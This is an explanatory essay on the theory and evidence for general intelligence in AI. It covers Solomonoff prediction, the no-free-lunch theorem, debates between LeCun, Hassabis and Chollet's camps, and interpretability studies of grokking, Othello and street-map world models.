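Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. That program alone contributes $2^{-100}$ to $M(x)$ for every opening stretch $x$ of the sequence, so $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-100}$. Arithmetic coding with this predictor would therefore need only about 100 bits to encode any opening stretch, however long. Whenever the predictor guesses the next bit wrongly, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the code length. It can therefore make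 at most 100 wrong guesses over the whole sequence.

The standard error bound uses squared errors instead. If the predictor gives the actual bit a probability of 0.9, its squared error is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$. The total squared error over the endless sequence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35, per bit of code length. For a code length of about 100 bits, the total is therefore at most about 35, and the average over the first million predictions is at most about 0.000035.

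The process can also be random, like a biased coin. If $\mu$ is the true process and $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity (Chollet's $H$), then, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a limit twice as large because they count the errors for both symbols.

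### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predictors to agents, which take actions and receive rewards. Their universal intelligence measure scores an agent $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum covers every environment $\mu$ a computer could simulate, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. No agent could have a separate built-in solution for each environment, so a high score requires learning. Unlike Chollet's formula, the measure doesn't deduct for prior knowledge, and it isn't limited to tasks that people value.

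Solomonoff, Legg and Hutter avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all possible problems equally, by preferring short programs. But this preference also makes Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence odd, because a 10-bit environment counts about $10^{27}$ times as much as a 100-bit one. An agent could fail in every environment as complicated as a kitchen and lose almost none of its score.

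Nobody can compute $M$ or $\Upsilon$. The exact value of $M$ depends on what every program eventually prints, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations to $M$, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. $\Upsilon$ also needs Kolmogorov complexities, as Chollet's formula does.

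The error bound therefore describes an ideal predictor and does not establish whether a finite network, trained by gradient descent on a finite amount of text, comes close to it. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) suggests that large models make it possible to bypass the uncomputable mixture. This claim is too strong, because even a perfectly trained network only matches the best predictor for its own training data, and that data may leave out a great deal.

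### Training on random programs

Researchers can at least make the training data more like Solomonoff's mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for a simple universal computer, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output. As the limits on program length and running time rise, the data comes closer to Solomonoff's mixture.

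Most random programs print something trivial, so the researchers chose each symbol of a program based on the two before it, which gave them 137 times as many useful programs. They also proved that almost any way of choosing programs keeps the mixture universal, as long as every program has some chance of appearing. The trained networks could compress data from tasks outside their training, such as reversing a string.

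Genewein and colleagues see language models as a larger version of the same experiment. On their account, the internet's text, code and mathematics are a heavily biased but approximately universal sample of processes. The approximation is loose, because the proof requires every program to have some chance of appearing, and a finite collection of human writing contains nothing from most of them. Large language models also depart measurably from the ideal. The forecasts of a Bayesian predictor like the mixture should not drift in a predictable direction as it continues its own sequence, but Genewein and colleagues cite tests in which language models' forecasts did.

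### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang and colleagues tested whether training on text produces a more general ability to compress. They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They fed it the data in 2,048-byte pieces, without further training. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

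| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data was almost entirely text. A small network with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both the image and the speech data. Supporters of the view would expect this difference because, on their account, only the large network learned something it could use beyond its training data.

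The percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so using it to compress a single gigabyte would make no sense. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and on combinations of these. Some beat standard compressors even when the model's size was counted, but they did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training. The ability to compress such unfamiliar data seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a billion weights, though the large models also learned from more varied text.

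Compressing images is still a modest ability. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model that learns this from the first few rows of an image can save a lot of space without representing the objects in the photograph or how light falls on them.

### How high the ceiling is

In his debate with Tsvi, Abram Demski accepts that a model trained only to predict human writing might be expected to stop at about the human level, because its ceiling is whatever people can produce in large quantities. Training on human judgements raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as a good answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised it again, to whatever developers can test, which includes performance far above the human level. The first method reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the second with reasoning models in September 2024. Demski expects more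 such changes, coming faster as AI helps with the research.

He also thinks that a system could achieve a lot without the kind of originality Tsvi has in mind. One possible ceiling is the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. A system that reached it would answer questions better than any human expert. A higher ceiling is the "inductive closure", which adds whatever can be inferred from patterns in that knowledge, then everything that follows from the additions, and so on.

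Abram himself judged that models were well short of the lower ceiling in 2025. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook does, but they made basic mistakes when he asked something slightly unusual. Their proofs of new theorems tended to assume what they were meant to prove. He guessed that better training would fix this, and the theorems AI systems have proved since suggest he was right.

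The deductive closure is a strange standard, though, because it already contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from today's axioms, along with endless conclusions that nobody would want. The hard part of mathematics is finding the useful ones, and people often do that by inventing a concept that makes them easier to see. Abram's argument shows that performance well above that of human experts is possible, but not that a system could reach it without new concepts.

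Tsvi's main reply is that mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, the hunches and the ideas they dropped after a few seconds. The training data therefore contains only faint traces of a mathematician's search, and a model could predict the text well without learning to search. Reinforcement learning partly answers this, because the model learns from its own attempts, including false starts. Abram expects that models trained to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent abstractions as they reason. By the end of the debate, he had lowered his probability of an AI-driven "intelligence explosion" before 2030 from about 50% to 30%.

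### Connecting the dots

Abram cites an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* as evidence that models can already infer things nobody has told them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 19 simple functions, such as $x + 14$ and "divide by 3 and round down", each with a meaningless six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training examples gave a function's name, a whole number from −99 to 98, and the result. The others combined functions or added numbers to them. None of the examples gave a function's definition.

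The researchers then asked the model what each name stood for, with no examples in its prompt and no chance to write out any reasoning. It wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, but had more trouble with those that both multiplied and added. It could also work backwards from a result to the input. In a separate test, it learned functions with large constants, such as $x + 883$.

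There were only 198 possible inputs, and the model saw each function's output for each input about 13 times. A lookup table with 198 entries per function would have been enough to do well on the training examples. The model still learned something it could put into words, though it was never trained to do so.

In another task, the model was trained only on the distances from "City 50337", which was Paris, to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Across five such hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. When it had to choose a typical food from the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. It did worse at combining what it had learned, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points on questions about applying one learned function to the result of another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all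 four tasks given to both, and both models are now old.

Tsvi thinks the model already had the idea and only attached a new name to it, so the experiment misses the important part of learning a concept. He is right about Paris and adding 14. Abram replies that it is too easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

Solomonoff's predictor complicates Tsvi's objection, because it also only picks from a list of existing programs, though its list contains every program. GPT-3.5 could pick only from what pretraining had given it and what it could build from that. The experiment shows that a network can find the right item from scattered evidence, but it provides little information about how large the network's list is.

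### Low error without the underlying process

The most serious objection is that a model can predict well without learning the process behind its data. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an unfamiliar sum in clock arithmetic. Learning the rule would reduce the loss on that token by 6.6 bits, but the average loss by less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases reduces the average far more. A model could therefore come very close to the best possible loss without learning clock arithmetic.

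*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor with nearly the best possible average loss can still predict badly in rare environments. If its average loss is within $\eta$ bits per sequence of the best possible, its extra squared error in an environment with a share $w$ of the training mixture can still be as large as about $\eta/w$. Li and Teng proved this by altering the ideal predictor to guess at random after a rare opening. The failure would be hard to notice from the average loss alone. If only one sequence in a million begins that way, guessing at random for the next 10,000 symbols raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits per sequence.

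Supporters can reply that, by the other half of Li and Teng's result, the extra squared error averaged over the training mixture is at most $0.69\,\eta$, so such failures have to be rare or small. Rare cases can also add up to a larger share of the data. For example, a million kinds of puzzle that each make up a billionth of the training data together make up 0.1% of it, so a method that solves all of them lowers the training loss far more than a trick that solves one. Li and Teng's guarantee for the average over a family of tasks likewise depends on the family's total share. This is the best reason to think that variety favours general methods, but it holds only if the puzzles share a method that gradient descent can find.

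Developers can also add data for an important family of tasks. If the family makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training mixture, the part of the limit due to imperfect training is about $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. At a share of 1%, that is $100\,\eta$. This is good engineering, but Chollet criticizes it, and developers can do it only for tasks they have thought of.

Chess gives supporters a stronger case against memorisation. Genewein and colleagues describe a network that learned to copy a strong chess program's evaluations of 530 million positions. It then played well and solved difficult puzzles without explicit search, although it had never seen most of the positions it faced. The network must have learned a good deal about how chess works, but it never quite matched the program, so it may have learned a good approximation to the program's method rather than the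 method itself.

Changing the training goal may not be enough to close such gaps. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a goal that rewards short descriptions. On a task with a simple underlying algorithm, this goal gave a better score to a simple solution that generalised well than to the alternatives, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find that solution.

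## The view that no intelligence is general

Chollet and the supporters of scale disagree about which systems could have general intelligence, but both think some system could. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that nothing has it, including people. Part of the case for this view is mathematical. If general intelligence is the ability to learn any structure, whether it is possible depends on what counts as a structure. If every way of assigning answers to questions counts, no learner does better on average than guessing.

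### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs they haven't seen, if every possible assignment of labels to inputs counts equally. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. For yes-or-no labels, the average error is 50%.

The smallest useful case has three inputs, A, B and C. A function labels each one yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner might guess that C has the same label as B, and another might guess the opposite label.

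| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right for four functions out of eight, and no other learner can do better or worse. The labels of A and B leave exactly two possible functions, which differ only on C. Any guess about C is right for one function and wrong for the other. This holds for each of the four possible pairs of labels, so the total is always four.

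The proof works for any number of inputs, because half of the functions that fit the training data say yes to any given unseen input. With $m$ possible inputs there are $2^m$ functions, and for every learner

$$\frac{1}{2^m} \sum_{f} \big(\text{error on unseen inputs when the true function is } f\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

In clock arithmetic with 97 possible answers, after a learner has seen 5,645 pairs, there are $97^{3764}$ ways to fill in the rest of the table, a number with more than 7,000 digits. The rule for addition gets every unseen pair right in only one of these tables. Averaged over all of them, it gets about 39 of the 3,764 unseen pairs right, or 1 in 97, the same as random guessing.

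### What the average assumes

Counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next symbol is as likely to be a 0 as a 1. Nearly all the functions in the average aren't structures, because no description of them is shorter than a list of their values.

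Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to justify the assumption that makes it better. He never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that giving all possible problems equal weight is also an assumption, and that Wolpert hasn't justified it. Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), more usefully emphasizes how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the real world.

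Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out a weaker result that does not depend on averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Such a situation is easy to construct for a program that predicts the next bit of a sequence. If each bit is the opposite of the program's guess, the program gets every bit wrong, and a second program that runs the first and reverses its guesses gets every bit right.

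This sequence is a structure, because a finite program generates all of it. Narrowing "any structure" to "any structure that a computer could generate" therefore isn't enough, because no program can learn all of those, however much data it receives. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem only because no program can compute it. Something similar happens outside contrived examples, as when a rock, paper, scissors player works out how an opponent plays and chooses moves to beat them.

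### People as specialists

LeCun also points to what people are bad at. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument on a podcast that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People are poor at chess, he said, because they lack the speed and memory to search through many moves. Computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. In his view, people think their own intelligence is general because they notice only the problems they can conceive of.

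This argument has some merit, since a rule that people can't grasp looks like noise to them, and they don't count noise as a problem they failed to solve. But some things look like noise to every learner. The LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated computer program chosen at random, and a commenter answers that nothing with limited computing power could do it. LeCun needs examples of structures that other learners can handle and people can't to show that people are specialised.

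He and three co-authors offer some examples in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They mention echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by sound, but their main example is again chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. He and his co-authors conclude that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to handle and badly outside it.

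Chess is an awkward example for the view that no intelligence is general. Humans didn't evolve to play it, but an ordinary adult can learn the rules in an afternoon and improve for years. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people can play chess, not on how many tasks they can learn.

### A replacement for artificial general intelligence

Much of the paper concerns definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to describe something achievable, to be consistent, and to allow people to measure progress. They find that the well-known ones all fail:

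- Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. They call this unachievable because a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks.
- Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that people can. They call this inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. Chollet's definition fails the same test, since he concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".
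- OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". They object that testing this would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. (The same wording appears a second time in their list, under another source, and there the fault is inconsistency.)

The argument about energy doesn't account for what tasks have in common. The clock rule with a variable modulus, for example, covers infinitely many tasks with barely more energy than one task takes. The charge of inconsistency is mostly a dispute about the word "general". *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a neuroscientist who had also used the no-free-lunch theorem against AGI, uses the word as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in a general proof, which allows no exceptions.

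In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The measure is how fast it learns new skills. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

Judging a system by how fast it learns avoids the endless list of tests. But speed alone, unlike Chollet's formula, doesn't account for prior knowledge. They also acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. And a system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would satisfy many of the definitions of AGI they reject. They disagree with those definitions less about the goal than about how to reach it.

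People who hold this view expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built it for that task, and they argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. *Response to Blake Richards* makes the good point in reply that a very capable person who needed to know a protein's shape would download AlphaFold or, if it didn't exist, read the research and try to invent it. Although folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, designing and building a system to do one is a lot like designing and building a system to do the other. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly notes that people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed.

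Whether a generalist is worth building depends on how much effort it takes compared with a specialist. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an example in which a system's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability. A system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. One with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, so if both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. If general ability makes each special skill easier to acquire, the generalist can be the better choice. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle which of these is the case.

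### Hassabis and the Turing machine

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. The Decoder reports that he said LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He reasoned that human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program.

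This claim is about what such architectures could do in principle. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

A system can be able to run a program without being able to learn it. An old laptop approximates a Turing machine and can run the rule for clock arithmetic, but only after someone writes the rule. Suppose a box has 30 switches and a light that is on for some settings and off for others. There are about 1.07 billion settings, and a 134-megabyte table can record whether the light is on for each one, so a laptop can represent any such function. But if the wiring is random, the only way to learn the function is to try every setting, which takes 34 years at one per second. With 100 switches, it would take 40 trillion years at a billion settings per second.

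Hassabis added "and data" to his conditions. But given data on every case, Chollet's hash table could also learn anything, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish a brain from a hash table.

A short underlying rule doesn't guarantee that learning is feasible. A good cipher turns a 128-bit key into a long stream of bits, which a short program can reproduce. The stream has structure, but someone without the key can't feasibly predict its next bit, even after seeing billions of earlier bits.

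Foundation models are also less powerful than Turing machines. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, and that writing out its reasoning doesn't remove the limit because it can take in only a finite amount of text. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people are limited too, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

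Hassabis was more persuasive about what people have achieved. He found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His opponents could reply that aircraft design draws on spatial reasoning and planning, which did evolve. But if they count every achievement as within the range of abilities that evolved, no achievement could be evidence that the range is broad.

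### Simple data and learners that prefer it

Learning works in practice, so real data must differ from the average case in Wolpert's theorem. Goldblum and colleagues measured the difference using Kolmogorov complexity. Real data compresses easily, while random data is almost never compressible, since at most one string in about 524,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with a standard program, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling the data.

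They also proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that explains the failure. Predicting labels well is a way of compressing them, so with enough examples, no model of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing on incompressible labels.

Simple data helps only a learner that prefers simple answers, so they looked for this preference in neural networks. One test used a convolutional network, a design made for images, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers gave it tables of data on such things as flight delays and turned each column into a pixel, so that being neighbours meant nothing. The network still predicted well. They explain this using a limit on the true risk. If a program of $K$ bits can state the function $h$ that the network has learned, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

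$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. For a 1,000-bit function and 100,000 examples, the true risk is at most 6 percentage points above the training error, with 99% probability. The limits they calculated for the networks accounted for most of their performance on held-out data.

Another test used number sequences written with short formulas. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed, and larger versions had a stronger preference for simple sequences. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. But untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights, also gave higher probabilities to simple sequences of two symbols, so part of the preference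 comes from the design of the network. The GPT-2 evidence is weaker, because "simple" meant only that a short block repeats. By that standard, a sequence with a 1 at each square-numbered position and 0s elsewhere is complex, although its rule is short.

Their last experiment addressed the idea that each problem needs its own specialist. GoogLeNet, a small image classifier, does better than a larger network on small datasets and worse on a large one. The researchers added the two networks' outputs together, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination did well on both small and large datasets without anyone choosing between the networks.

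These results are a good answer to the argument that the theorem prevents one learner from doing many things. They don't show that simplicity is special in itself, because the limit on the true risk holds for any ranking of functions that the researcher fixes in advance, including one that puts complicated functions first. Ranking by simplicity works because simple functions fit real data, which is Wolpert's point about alignment. The limit also covers only new cases from the training distribution, as a held-out test does.

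### Which structures a general learner has to learn

"Any structure" therefore has to mean any structure from a broad class in which some structures count for more than others. It can't mean every function, everything a computer could generate, or even everything with a short program. The three views define the class differently.

Chollet calls his class "scope", and for human-like intelligence it lies within human experience. Supporters of prediction at scale start from Solomonoff's class, which gives shorter programs more weight, but in practice they rely on the processes behind a model's training data. LeCun's side argues that the right class depends on the learner. On this view, evolution shaped the class for people, a machine's class depends on its design and training, and the structures worth learning are the useful ones.

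The same test can matter more under one of these classes than under another. Suppose that in a video game, objects swap places whenever the score is a prime number. The rule is short, so it has a high weight in Solomonoff's class. The game is unlike anything in ordinary life, so Chollet might leave it out of a fair comparison with people, and LeCun's side would question its usefulness. A model's failure to learn the game would be a much bigger problem for someone who expects scale to produce a nearly universal learner than for someone who expects it to match people at human tasks.

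### Why there may be no single scale

Even if people agreed on a class, they would still have to decide how to rank systems within it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that no single number can measure it, because nobody can list and weight all these goals and environments without making arbitrary choices.

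Suppose an AI system scores 90 for mathematics and 30 for practical tasks, and a person scores 60 and 80. If both scores count equally, the person has the higher average, 70 to 60. If mathematics counts three times as much, the AI system has the higher average, 75 to 65. Chollet's formula involves a similar choice about how much value to place on each task, and Legg and Hutter's involves a choice of programming language, which determines which environments are simple.

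Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. In their view, one bizarre failure is therefore weak evidence against a system's general ability, and a high IQ test score is weak evidence for it.

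A system that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, ranks above it however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument is strongest when each side is clearly better at some tasks, as with a person and a current language model.

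## Whether networks learn the rule behind their data

If training on varied data produces general learning, a network trained on the output of a simple rule should learn to compute that rule. It should instead learn many local shortcuts if training only fits the data, and these would match the rule on familiar cases but fail elsewhere. Either kind of network can do well on held-out examples, so researchers have to look inside it or test it on unusual cases. Most use small domains whose rules they already know, such as clock arithmetic, a board game, a street map or a solar system.

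### Addition as rotation

Power and colleagues found that a network can memorise its training data first and generalise much later, which they called grokking. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the possible problems and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get nearly everything right. With less training data, generalisation took longer. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, a rule hardly longer than the others they tried, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the possible problems.

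These results don't show what the successful networks learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and then studied its weights.

The network adds by rotation. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number 60 is a turn through 60/113 of the circle and 80 is a turn through 80/113. Together they make 140/113, which is one full circle plus 27/113, so the hand ends at 27. That is the right answer, and nothing had to subtract 113. The network does the same with sines and cosines:

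1. It turns each input $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. These are the coordinates of a hand that moves $k$ marks for every unit.
2. It multiplies the coordinates for $a$ and $b$ to get those of the sum. For example, $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.
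4. It adds up the scores for several values of $k$ and favours the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency, $k = 1$, would separate neighbouring answers poorly, because the right answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

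To test whether the network uses the waves found in it, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the network computes a compact rule. Like the rule with 97 built in, though, this rule works for only one size of clock, because every angle is a multiple of a 113th of a circle.

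The late improvement also looks less sudden inside the network. The network memorised the data during its first 1,400 passes. The rotation method then formed gradually, up to about pass 9,400, while performance on held-out pairs stayed poor. Accuracy rose sharply only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. Their networks didn't generalise without weight decay or a similar pressure. Weight decay can't be the only cause, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that also generalises late without it.

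Later work has found the rotation method in more networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks trained with several different learning rules, and all of them scored at least 0.976 on a measure that falls below 0.6 for a rival trigonometric method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that had to add numbers shown as pictures. The odd choice of frequencies seems to be largely a matter of chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one wins.

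The delay before generalisation is less universal. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of network sizes that consistently generalised late shrank as the modulus grew. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size generalised late in all ten runs.

Language models train on most of their text about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it all before generalising, but a similar delay can still occur with grammar. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested models at different points in pretraining on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. After accounting for which key phrases had already appeared in training, they found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. After the models generalised, their internal representations of grammar also better predicted which sentence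 was acceptable. This suggests the models learned something general about grammar, but it doesn't identify a rule as exactly as the work on clock arithmetic does.

### A board inside the network

Othello is a harder case because the network has to keep track of a changing board. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

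A second network's training data excluded all games that open on square C5, one of the four possible first moves. The network still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games with that opening. Those games could not occur under its training distribution, so this is out-of-distribution generalisation, though a mild form, since different openings can lead to the same board.

Li and colleagues then looked for a world model, an internal representation of how a domain's states are related and how they change. They used probes, small models trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes on an untrained network misclassified roughly a quarter. But the best probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have computed the board from traces of the moves.

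To rule this out, they edited the activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. If the network used this board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, where memorised games could not have helped the network, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

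Later work also removed the doubt about the probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a probe that only takes weighted sums can read this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such a probe with a baseline that ignores changes of colour. The probe was right about 99% of squares and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so the network must keep track of the changes. The result also extends beyond one small transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the board's layout from games. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar findings for chess.

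### The streets of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks the state of a game. If Connect Four had 1,000 rows and play continued until the board was full, a program that picked columns at random would nearly always make a legal move, although it had no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for stricter tests.

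Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. Some networks were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

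The networks did much worse on stricter tests. One test checked whether two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, allow the same continuations, as they should. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, but to fit the routes they needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They got a much better map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, so occasional errors didn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

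They then forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of routes that still reached the destination legally.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

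Shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means about a third of journeys include at least one. The shortest-route network failed on 34% of journeys, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make it fail on almost any route.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) partly defended the random-walk network by showing that it contains an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited the encoded position to put the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn from there in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit. A separate part of the network acts as a compass that favours turns towards the destination.

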